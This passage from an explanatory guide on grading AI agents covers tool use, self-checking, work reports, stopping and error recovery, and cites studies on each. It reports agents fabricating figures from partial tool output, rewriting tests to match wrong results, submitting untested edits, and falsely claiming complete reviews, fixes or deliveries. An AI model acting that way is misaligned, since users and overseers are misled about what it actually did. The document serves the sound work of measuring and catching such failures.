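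*WEFT* (Mao, He et al., 2026) generates long tasks for training agents by linking smaller ones in a graph, with a link wherever one subtask depends on information or a change produced by another. A rubric writer could draw the same kind of graph and penalise only broken links. The criterion should also rely on the agent's tool calls, because an agent can announce a phase without carrying it out.

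### Four parts of tool use

Within each subtask, the agent has to choose a tool, fill in its arguments (the inputs to the call), read what comes back, and avoid waste or harm along the way. An invented example shows what a rubric might ask of an agent handling a refund for a broken lamp:

| Part | Criterion | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Looks up the purchase in the order database | Searches the shop's public website |
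| Filling its arguments | Refunds the price the customer paid | Refunds the current list price |
| Reading its output | Says the refund is pending if the tool returns "pending" | Says the money has arrived |
| Avoiding waste and harm | Issues one refund | Issues another because the confirmation was slow |

A single score for tool use would not distinguish these errors. Wan and colleagues' action scale, for example, covers badly formatted actions and the wrong choice of tool, but their reasoning scale covers misinterpreted evidence, so an agent could misread every result and still get full marks for its actions.

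### Matching calls and checking state

An evaluator can grade tool use by writing down the correct calls and comparing the agent's calls with them. For the lamp, the correct calls might be to look up the order, read the returns policy and issue a refund of $38. The comparison is quick, doesn't require working tools, and shows exactly which argument was wrong. But a strict comparison fails an agent that reads the policy before looking up the order, or that makes a harmless extra search for the order number. The evaluator can ignore the sequence of calls or any extra ones, but then has to predict which differences matter.

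The other way is to check the state the calls leave behind. If the database ends up with one $38 refund on the right order and no other changes, the agent passes, whatever calls it made. τ-bench, the simulated help desk, uses this method. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses it partly because comparing databases removes subjective judgment from the outcome.

An objective grader can consistently give wrong scores if the expected state it compares against is wrong. *J-tau* (October 2026), a Japanese version, repaired invalid tasks inherited from the original, including 6 of 50 in the airline domain and 12 of 114 in retail. Its 114 telecom tasks needed no repairs.

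A state check also misses anything that leaves no trace in the database. If the right response is to refuse a refund, the correct final state is the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing will pass. The database also can't show whether the agent told the customer the truth. Later versions of the benchmark partly address this. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes τ³-Bench as having natural-language assertions about what the agent should do, alongside a shared database. When the researchers checked whether these assertions were consistent with the task descriptions, the airline tasks got a perfect score and the retail tasks averaged 0.83 out of 1. The retail score is lower partly because of how the benchmark's designers wrote the tasks, since an assertion can draw on database records that the description omits.

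According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the banking version has 97 tasks, and programs grade all but one of them fully deterministically. Its metric is pass^k, which counts a task only if the agent solves it in all *k* independent attempts. An agent with an 80% chance on every attempt would pass four in a row only 41% of the time, so the metric heavily penalizes inconsistency. It also gives no partial credit for a nearly correct final state.

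Published scores for the family are hard to compare because the versions and tasks differ. In Mao and colleagues' September 2026 comparison of open-weight models on τ²-Bench, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the highest average at 81.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 80.3%, with 96.2% in telecom and 63.8% in airline. Invalid airline tasks may explain some of the gap between telecom and airline.

*WEFT* combines state checks with partial credit. Each long task has a set of checkpoints covering the subtasks and the overall goal. A program checks each one using changes to the database or workspace and the results that tools returned. The returned results let it grade lookups, which don't change any state. The agent has to meet all of a checkpoint's conditions to pass it, and the score is the share of checkpoints passed. *WEFT* uses one correct run to develop and test the checks, but agents don't have to repeat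 that run's sequence of calls.

Training algorithms can also use checkpoints to reward specific parts of a run. When Mao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model using the average score for the whole run, its τ²-Bench result fell from 64.0% to 63.2%. When they rewarded each subtask according to its own check, the result rose to 67.6%. This is probably because a score for the whole run also rewards the bad steps in a mostly good run.

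Even so, writing reliable checks was difficult. Before this training, the researchers compared the programs' scores with those of a model applying a rubric, and kept only the 1,954 of 5,000 candidate tasks where the two were sufficiently correlated. For the other 3,046, the model's scores could have been wrong rather than the programs', but the mismatch is still a reason to test executable checks before trusting them.

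### Waste and harm

A state check catches harmful actions, such as a second refund, if they change something it compares. It can't detect wasted effort, because an agent that runs the same search 30 times leaves the database in the same state as one that runs it once.

Jang and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the share of criteria met by the number of steps, then averaging across tasks. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on this measure, at 1.15% per step against 1.06%. But a step is one call to the model, and GPT-5.4 took about two actions per call on average, while Opus always took one. The measure therefore reflects waiting time better than it reflects how few actions an agent takes. An agent can also score higher by leaving work unfinished. One that meets two of six criteria in 10 steps scores 3.3% per step, while one that meets all six in 60 steps scores 1.7%. Comparing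 efficiency only among successful runs is safer.

A step count doesn't show which steps were wasted. In *SkillForgeBench*, Gemini 3.6 Flash took an average of 47.0 steps and met every completion criterion on 18.4% of tasks, while Sonnet 4.6 took 15.5 steps and did so on 28.5%. But Opus 4.8 took more steps than Sonnet and did better still. A criterion can instead target repetition without progress. During training, *WEFT* uses a program to flag turns in which the agent repeats itself to no effect or makes malformed calls, and gives those turns no positive reward even if the subtask succeeds.

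### Misread outputs and invented results

An agent can choose the right tool, fill in every argument correctly, waste nothing and still give a false answer because it misread the result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) studied this by deliberately breaking tools. The agents had 30 tasks with known answers and eight tools for work such as reading files, querying databases and fetching web data. On each run, one chosen tool call failed in one of nine ways. Some failures were open, such as a refusal of permission, and others were silent, such as a query that appeared to succeed but returned only some of the rows. Every task had another route to the answer.

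Four models made 2,100 runs with faults. Claude Opus 5.5 graded each final answer as correct, fabricated (stating wrong or unsupported values) or an honest failure, which included reporting that the data was unavailable and giving no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
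| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A rubric that recorded only correct answers would score the two models similarly. The difference matters because a user can deal with missing data much more easily than with a wrong number they have no reason to doubt.

Agents also fabricated more often when a tool returned partial data than when it refused permission. They fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% of runs with refused permission, where they failed honestly in 78.1%. In one example, an agent that had received only half of the rows reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct figure was $48,750. The rate for partial data is probably an underestimate, because the fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred,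 for example when the result was a single row that couldn't be shortened.

A controlled comparison kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. The effect was clear for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% against 33%). These results support the paper's explanation that agents often accept plausible data without noticing anything wrong. The evidence is weaker for its broader claim that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, and the comparison included only four models, none of them at the frontier.

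Grading only the calls would miss the revenue error, because the agent made the right query with the right arguments and its calls could match the reference exactly. Comparing database states would miss it too, because the query only read data. A rubric needs a criterion for how the agent interpreted the output, separate from any criterion for what it does after noticing an error.

A criterion that every figure in the answer must come from a tool's output can miss fabrication from partial data. Kaynar and colleagues tried a similar rule in a system that monitored agents during their runs. Programs checked whether the stated values appeared in the tool outputs, and recalculated some totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. Used alone, these checks didn't reduce fabrication from partial data, which was 40.7% with them and 38.3% without them, because the false total was the correct sum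 of the rows the agent had received. Telling agents never to invent values didn't help with partial data either, although it reduced fabrication when tools returned explicit errors.

The criterion therefore has to cover completeness. For the revenue task, it could require the total to include every row in the table, or the answer to state that some rows are missing. To apply this criterion, the grader needs the correct total or the true number of rows, because the trajectory may contain no sign that anything is missing. It also helps to grade the answer instead of the agent's behaviour. When two models sorted runs into categories such as retry loops, drift and fabrication, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they compared the final answers with the known results, kappa was 0.91.

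## Scoring whether agents check their own work

An agent that has added up only half of a sales table can find its mistake by counting the rows in the original. Many rubric writers try to reward this with a criterion such as "the agent verifies its work before finishing", which combines four questions:

- Did the agent check its work?
- If the work contained an error, did the check find it?
- If the check found an error, did the agent repair it?
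- Did the agent's final report say truthfully what it had checked?

The answers can differ within a single run. An agent might run fifty tests that all miss the fault, or it might find the fault, fail to fix it and report the failure.

### Finding out whether there was an error to catch

The grade at the end of a run can't show whether a check worked. If the final solution is correct, the agent may have repaired an error or may never have made one. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) get around this by grading what the agent had before it started checking. They collected 2,669 runs by ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and analysed each run in four steps:

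1. Three models read the trajectory and find the first complete solution, which is the earliest point at which the agent could have submitted its work. The solution may be wrong, but a plan or a half-written file doesn't count.
2. The same models, which don't see the official grade, record whether the agent then checked the solution. They label the result of the first round of checks as an error, no error or unresolved (for example, because a test timed out).
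3. A program repeats the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to the first complete solution, and the benchmark's official grader scores it.
4. The researchers compare the result of the agent's check with the official grade, then look at whether the solution was correct at the end of the run.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Its first full proof would have failed the official grader. GLM-5.2 then checked the proof by compiling the file, and the compiler rejected one step. It replaced that step, compiled the file again and finished with a correct proof.

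In the metrics, *v* is 1 if the agent checked its first complete solution, *c* is 1 if that solution was correct, and *f* is 1 if the final solution was correct; each is 0 otherwise. The result of the check is *z*. P is the share of runs, and averages are over the ten agents.

| Metric | In words | In symbols | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Complete solutions that the agent checked | P(*v* = 1, given a complete solution) | 99.53% |
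| Verification outcome rate | Checks that gave a usable result | P(*z* ≠ unresolved, given *v* = 1) | 99.36% |
| Error detection rate | Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | P(*z* = error, given *c* = 0) | 61.43% |
| Error-signal precision | Error results where the solution was in fact wrong | P(*c* = 0, given *z* = error) | 92.65% |
| Correct pass rate | Correct solutions that passed the check | P(*z* = no error, given *c* = 1) | 90.25% |
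| Verification pass reliability | Passes where the solution was in fact correct | P(*c* = 1, given *z* = no error) | 51.52% |
| Repair success rate | Detected errors that the agent repaired by the end | P(*f* = 1, given *c* = 0 and *z* = error) | 49.36% |

When a check reported an error, it was nearly always right, but a pass was correct only about half the time.

### Why a pass can be worth little more than a coin toss

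It may seem odd that a check can pass 90% of correct solutions while only about half of its passes are correct. The explanation is that most first solutions were wrong. On average, 31.93% were correct, so out of 100 first solutions, about 32 would be correct and 68 wrong. Applying the average rates gives:

| | Check finds no error | Check finds an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 29 | 3 | 32 |
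| Wrong solutions | 26 | 42 | 68 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Of the 55 solutions that pass, 29 (53%) are correct. (The measured figure is slightly lower because Luo and colleagues calculated the percentage for each of the ten agents and then averaged them.) The check passes only 39% of the wrong solutions, but there are so many wrong solutions that they make up nearly half of the passes. If 80 of the 100 solutions had been correct, the same check would have passed about 72 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so 90% of the passing solutions would have been correct.

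Pass reliability, the share of passes that are correct, depends on the quality of both the agent's first solutions and its checks. Qwen3.5-9B's checks caught 69.8% of its wrong solutions, while GPT-5.5's caught only 49.6%, though GPT-5.5's errors may have been harder to spot. Yet a pass was correct 29.8% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 64.2% for GPT-5.5, whose first solutions were right about four times as often. Pass reliability is the measure needed to decide whether to trust a pass. Comparing how well agents check requires the detection rate, the share of wrong solutions caught, ideally on the same set of errors.

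### Why "the agent ran a check" barely separates agents

All ten agents checked their first complete solutions in at least 98% of runs. They differed far more in what happened next, as these six show:

| Agent | First solution correct | Checked | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 99.6% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 99.2% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
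| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 100% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 100% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 100% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 100% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

Scoring agents on whether they ran a check would give all six models almost the same marks, partly because the definition of a check was generous. Listing a folder to confirm that a file exists counts as a check, and it passes if the file is there. The software connecting the models to the terminal included no instruction to test their work, so the habit probably comes from the models, although agents in other software might check less.

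Repair success has an almost perfect correlation with final accuracy (0.98), partly because every repaired run also counts as a correct final solution. In the illustration, the agents would repair about 21 of the 42 detected errors, and these repaired runs would make up more than a third of all correct final solutions.

The detection rate covers only the first round of checks, so an agent that missed an error then could still find it later. The annotating models also counted an error as detected if it was visible in the check's output, even if the agent overlooked it. Some agents recorded as failing to repair an error may therefore not have noticed it. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three annotating models were 77% to 87% accurate. That is too low to rank agents a few points apart, but annotation mistakes can't explain the gap between checking 99.5% of solutions and catching 61%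 of the wrong ones.

Telling an agent to check its work does little to improve the checks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. The prompts ranged from no mention of checking to an instruction not to submit unless the check was convincing. Between those extremes, the share of runs in which the agent compared its answer with reference data rose only from 19% to 22%. In about three quarters of runs, the agent checked only the format of its answer. When the researchers added a tool that scored the answer against the reference solution, comparisons with reference data roughly tripled, but few real tasks come with such a tool. Agents prompted to verify their work mostly check its format, and a rubric should give little credit for that.

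Training can improve checking and repair more than prompting does. Luo and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-27B, write the first complete solution, then had GLM-5.2 take over to check and repair it. They trained the small model only on GLM-5.2's part of the run, and its success rate rose from 46.4% to 63.3%. Training it on runs that GLM-5.2 had done entirely by itself raised the rate to 55.1%.

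### Checks too narrow for the conclusion

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines how wrong solutions get past an agent's own checks. Six models wrote programs that simulate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. The researchers analysed all 249 runs in which an agent submitted a program that failed independent tests. They sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checking into six types, and a run could have several.

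| Weakness | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Tests cover only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation, though a wrong program can also produce a symmetric one |
| Tests share an error with the program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in the same way in both |
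| Agent changes the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent edits the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the untested version |
| Tolerance is too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed |

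These percentages describe failed runs only. Agents may test just as narrowly in successful runs, so the table doesn't show how much narrow testing raises the risk of failure. Classifying the runs also required judgment, and the three models that graded them gave identical sets of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases. A fourth model decided the rest.

An agent that writes both a program and its tests can easily make the same mistake in both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a general problem with checks that share evidence with the work, and recommends that agents state what they checked and where. Hamdi and colleagues gave the tests to a separate agent, which could run the program but not read its source code. In one run, the first program's result differed from a known solution by only about 10⁻¹¹. The tester tried other shapes and loads, and eventually exposed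 a wrong derivative that the original comparison had missed.

The estimated chance of succeeding in all three attempts was 88.8% when GPT-6 Astra wrote the program and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. However, the models working alone had to answer in one go without running any code, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a separate tester.

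A check can also pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory, and "flushing" sends it on immediately. The user had reported that the flush command had no effect. Qwen3-Coder-30B left that command broken and made the program flush every time it wrote anything. The official test wrote text, called the flush command, wrote more text and then confirmed that a flush had happened at some point, so it passed because of the writes. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before calling the command, the repair failed. The repair also caused a crash with outputs that supported writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

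In another of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke a function that the testing software needed in order to start, so both test suites returned no result. The agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. A test command in the trajectory is therefore weak evidence that the agent checked its work. The grader also needs to see that the test ran the code in question and that its result depends on the behaviour the user asked for.

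### Comparing the report with the record

The person who receives the work may see only the agent's account of these checks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied such accounts in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They sampled 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Of those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

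One researcher judged whether each claim was faithful by comparing it with the conversation and tool outputs that came before the report, and a second verified the judgment. A faithful claim needed evidence about the same object, in the same version and under the same conditions. A claim was unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the record established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. If evidence was missing, the researchers left the claim unresolved and did not count it against the report, so the true share could be higher than 37%. The sample comes from early adopters working in public repositories, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

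The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 235 of these (69.3%), the agent had overstated its success. The other types were misreported observations (13.3%), faulty technical explanations (12.4%) and evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version (8.3%), with some overlap. These shares may not apply to unfaithful reports in general, because users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a faulty technical explanation.

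Most of these agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the changes the user wanted were still missing. Another tested a plugin for 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program and told the user the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful report would have said that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it with the real program.

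Such mistakes take up users' time. Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity.

Graders can compare a report with the record more easily when the task covers a countable set of items. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. A program counted a file as read if a tool's output contained even one line unique to that file. Despite this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, they falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the unread files 27.5% of the time, and disclosed the gap in the rest.

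A criterion that penalizes only false claims would miss agents that don't mention their review was incomplete. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but failed to mention the gap in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs, but never left the gap unmentioned without also making that claim. Agents that made false claims also missed the defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

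Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared completion reports with the recorded actions and files. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the coding agent vouched for code whose final version had never been run.

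An outcome score can't reward an agent for honestly reporting a failed attempt. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips by a route it didn't yet have permission to use, and the tool blocked it. One agent acknowledged the failed attempt, while the other said it had delivered the clips. Both received full reward because the grader checked only the final state. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the agent's report separately from the task.

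A grader needs to compare the agent's report with the record of what the agent did, since some graders take a confident report as evidence of success. Yang and colleagues built such a grader by giving GPT-6 Astra the categories of unfaithful claim to look for. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and was right about 90.9% of the claims it flagged. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7% and was right about 78.8% of those it flagged. The grader given the categories was still sometimes too strict. It once rejected a claim that an installation had created a particular file because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it.

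### Stopping too early and too late

An agent uses its checks to decide when it has finished. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long coding agents carry on after solving a task. They saved every version of the code during each run and tested it afterwards. If a run has *S* steps and the code first passes the official tests at step *F*, then:

share of the run after the first correct version = (*S* − *F*) / *S*

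If an agent reaches a correct version at step 30 of a 50-step run, the remaining 20 steps are extra, and the run scores 20/50, or 40%. In the study's main experiments, with two models on two sets of software repairs, the median score for successful runs was between 35% and 60%. Across all the settings where the researchers classified the steps, agents used 48% to 63% of the extra steps for checks such as running tests, and much of the rest for reading more code. In 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken one.

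Some of those steps are useful, because the agent can't see the official tests and so doesn't know at step 30 that it has succeeded. On TerminalBench, agents would have got only 32% of tasks correct if they had stopped at their first complete solution, instead of the 57% they eventually reached. A rubric can fairly penalise repeated checks that add no new information, or an edit that breaks working code, but it shouldn't penalise every check after a correct solution.

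*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which an agent stops too late if it keeps reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. It stops too early if it ends the run before meeting the stated requirements. Both errors are easier to grade because they depend on what the agent delivered, not on what it could have known.

An agent can make the right repairs but declare success too early. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents have an hour to restore a failing computer system. In 55% of runs with a usable record, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but some of these agents declared success before the system had recovered. Sometimes a restart was still in progress, but more often the agent had not cleared damage left by the original fault, such as a backlog of work. On eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that declared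 success within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that waited five minutes or more. A criterion should therefore require the agent to confirm that the system is working normally, not to wait for a set time.

Agents may also treat submitting their work as a reason to stop. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) studied AutoLab, where agents can submit work for grading several times within a budget. In 65.6% of runs, the agent stopped voluntarily, after using a median of 32% of the budget. The last submission before stopping was the agent's best so far only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for its other submissions.

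When something makes a task impossible, the agent has to decide when to stop trying. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents software to repair and introduced obstacles, such as a folder the agents had no permission to edit. For each run, a program marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence to know it needed outside help. Agents reached that point in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps, but in about a third of runs they continued until they had used all 80 steps.

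Adding a tool for asking a human for help cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also led the agent, in ten runs, to give up on a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry. A criterion that rewards asking for help should therefore also require the agent to have made a reasonable attempt first. In nearly all its requests for help, the agent named the obstacle, but in 35.7% it did not fully explain what it had already done and checked, which the person taking over needs to know.

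### Criteria that demand evidence

A useful criterion names the check, the version of the work it applies to and the evidence that the grader should look for. Suppose a shop's invoicing program calculates the wrong tax on refunds. The agent has to fix it, and the shop's accountant has supplied some worked examples. An invented set of criteria might be:

| Criterion | Evidence for the grader | What would fail |
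|---|---|---|
| After its last edit, the agent runs a refund through the program and gets the right tax | The order of edits and tests, and the test's output | The tests pass, then the agent edits the code again and submits it |
| The tests include a full refund, a partial refund and an ordinary sale | The inputs to each test | The agent tests only a full refund |
| The expected amounts come from the accountant's examples | The source of the numbers in the tests | The agent calculates them with the program's own formula |
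| If a test fails, the agent corrects the program, or shows from the examples that the test was wrong | The edits after the failure | The agent changes the expected amount to match the output |
| Every claim in the report that something works matches a test that ran and passed | The report beside the test outputs | The agent writes "all invoices are correct" after testing one refund |
| The report names any requested case that the agent did not test | The request beside the list of tests | The agent doesn't mention that it skipped partial refunds |

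The criterion about failed tests is conditional, like the seat-price criterion for the AirAsia flight, so the grader should drop it if no test fails.

None of these criteria directly measures whether the agent can detect errors, because the grader doesn't know whether the first solution contained one. An evaluator can measure that by replaying the run, as Luo and colleagues did, or by planting a known error in the material and seeing whether the agent finds it.

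The criteria for the agent's report must guard against vagueness, since an agent can avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by writing three reports on the same run, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same task score but different reporting scores. For the invoicing program, the agent might accurately report that full refunds now match the accountant's examples and that partial refunds remain untested. If it could earn as many points by writing only that "some issues may remain", the evaluator should add a criterion requiring the agent to state what it has established.

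## Scoring recovery from errors

Many errors occur long before an agent's final check, and the agent has to deal with them during the task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking up a flight on Delta's website. It clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It recognised the mistake one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the site and resumed the search.

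The flight agent quickly detected its mistake, found the cause and repaired the effects, because the mistake was on the screen. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was auditing subscriptions. At step 14, it skipped seven real automatic payments and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the false charges were in a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting only the post would leave the memo wrong, and the agent could not correct either one properly without going back to the bank records.

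Under a single criterion such as "recovers from errors", an agent that never noticed the false charges would score zero, and so would one that traced them to the bank records but didn't fix the memo. Scoring detection, diagnosis and repair separately is more informative.

An evaluator can study recovery by reading ordinary runs and marking each error and whether the agent fixed it. This captures the errors that agents make on their own, but each agent faces a different set. The evaluator can instead restart an agent from a state that already contains a known error. Preparing these states takes much more work, but it lets the evaluator control how long ago the error happened and what the agent knows about it.

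### Restarting agents after a mistake

Hu and colleagues took the second approach in OS-RecoveryEval, using the 184 tasks of MyPCBench, the personal computer benchmark:

1. Six agents attempted every task three times. If an agent failed all three attempts, the researchers kept the failed run with the highest rubric score. This gave them 619 failed runs.
2. Annotators found the root cause of each failure, meaning the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. The researchers repaired unrelated earlier slips, so that each run contained one error.
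3. They replayed each run and stopped it 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after the error, leaving out any point after the run had ended or the error had become obvious. This produced 2,250 restart states.
4. The agent that had made the error took over from each state. It recovered only if it went on to meet every criterion in the task's rubric.

Each agent took over from every state three times, with a different amount of information about the error each time. In one run, it was told only to continue and complete the task. In another, it was told that an earlier step contained an error. In the third, it was also told the step, the application and the type of error. If an agent recovers only when it knows that an error exists, the obstacle was detecting the error. If it also needs the location, the obstacle was finding the cause. If it fails even with all this information, it either can't repair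 the damage or can't do the rest of the task.

| Agent | Restarts | Noticed the error unaided | Recovered, no hint | Recovered, told of an error | Recovered, told where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
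| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 19.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 20.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Telling the agents that there was an error raised the number of recoveries across all six from 102 to 145, and telling them where it was raised the number to 226. Even with the location, the three strongest agents failed in 58% to 69% of their restarts.

The two hints helped with different kinds of error. In restarts immediately after the mistake, 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries were from slips such as clicking the wrong button, and neither hint increased that number. Of the 15 recoveries added by the first hint, 13 involved misread screens or misjudged progress. Of the 23 added by giving the location, 19 involved faulty plans, which may leave nothing on the screen that looks wrong. No agent had recovered from a faulty plan unaided.

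Agents usually failed to repair an error even after finding its source. In 1,539 restarts, the error lay in a different application from the one the agent was using. Without a hint, agents went back to the right application in 33.0% of these restarts, compared with 93.0% when they knew the location. Only about a tenth of the runs that returned to it recovered, whatever the hint. A rubric that gave full recovery credit for identifying the cause would greatly overstate how often these agents recovered.

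No agent recovered unaided when restarted 25 steps after the error. The agents kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, so by then they could no longer see the mistake, and Hu and colleagues consider this a key reason for the failures. But the strongest models had very few restarts at that distance: 2 for GPT 5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10 for Kimi-K3. At 20 steps, these three had recovered in 3 of 30 restarts. At the same rate they would recover about twice in 19, so getting none could easily be chance. The other three agents account for the remaining 161 restarts, but they rarely recovered at any distance. Recovery clearly gets harder as the number of steps since the error grows, but the evidence for a sudden drop once the screenshot disappears is weaker.

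The results also don't show whether GPT 5.5 or Opus 4.8 recovers better. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the ordinary tasks and Opus 68.9%, so GPT 5.5's restarts come from a smaller and probably harder set of failures. The grading adds uncertainty too, because people and the grading model each counted 29 recoveries in a sample of 245 restarts but agreed on only 22.

### Why ordinary runs give higher recovery rates

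Duan and colleagues found much higher correction rates in ordinary runs. Their ReInBench dataset contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs, including runs that succeeded. Two models flagged possible errors and three researchers checked them. Agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on web tasks (32.8%). The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one took 78.

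The two studies could correctly report different recovery rates for the same agent because they use different denominators. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, fixes 55 of them within a few steps and leaves the other 45. Duan and colleagues would report a recovery rate of 55%. Hu and colleagues test only root causes, which they define as errors the agent did not undo, so they would exclude the 55 it fixed. If they restarted the agent once from each of the other 45 and it recovered in 9 of those runs, they would report 20%.

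Other choices widen the gap. OS-RecoveryEval leaves out every task that an agent completed in any of its three attempts. Its average also gives more weight to errors that stay hidden for a long time, because such an error can supply six restart states, while one that surfaces quickly may supply only one.

The studies also define success differently. Duan and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it removes the particular error, even if it never acknowledges the problem and later fails the task. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they fixed every error, 18.0% of those in which they fixed only some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. Agents were therefore no more likely to complete the task when they fixed some errors than when they fixed none, though the runs may also have differed in difficulty.

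The agents in ReInBench used older models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 on the desktop, and GPT-5 on the web. The lower OS-RecoveryEval figures are not evidence that newer models are worse at recovery. The ReInBench rate is useful for deciding whether to give an agent a few more steps before intervening. The OS-RecoveryEval rate describes what happens to errors an agent has already missed.

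A recovery rate also doesn't measure how many errors an agent made. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9% of its errors and Kimi K2.5 fixed 60.9%, but Sonnet left more errors unfixed per run (0.35 compared with 0.31). This is because Sonnet made 343 errors in 339 runs, while Kimi made 271 in 343. Evaluators should report unfixed errors per run beside the recovery rate, because those are the errors that reach the user.

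### Separating recovery from competence

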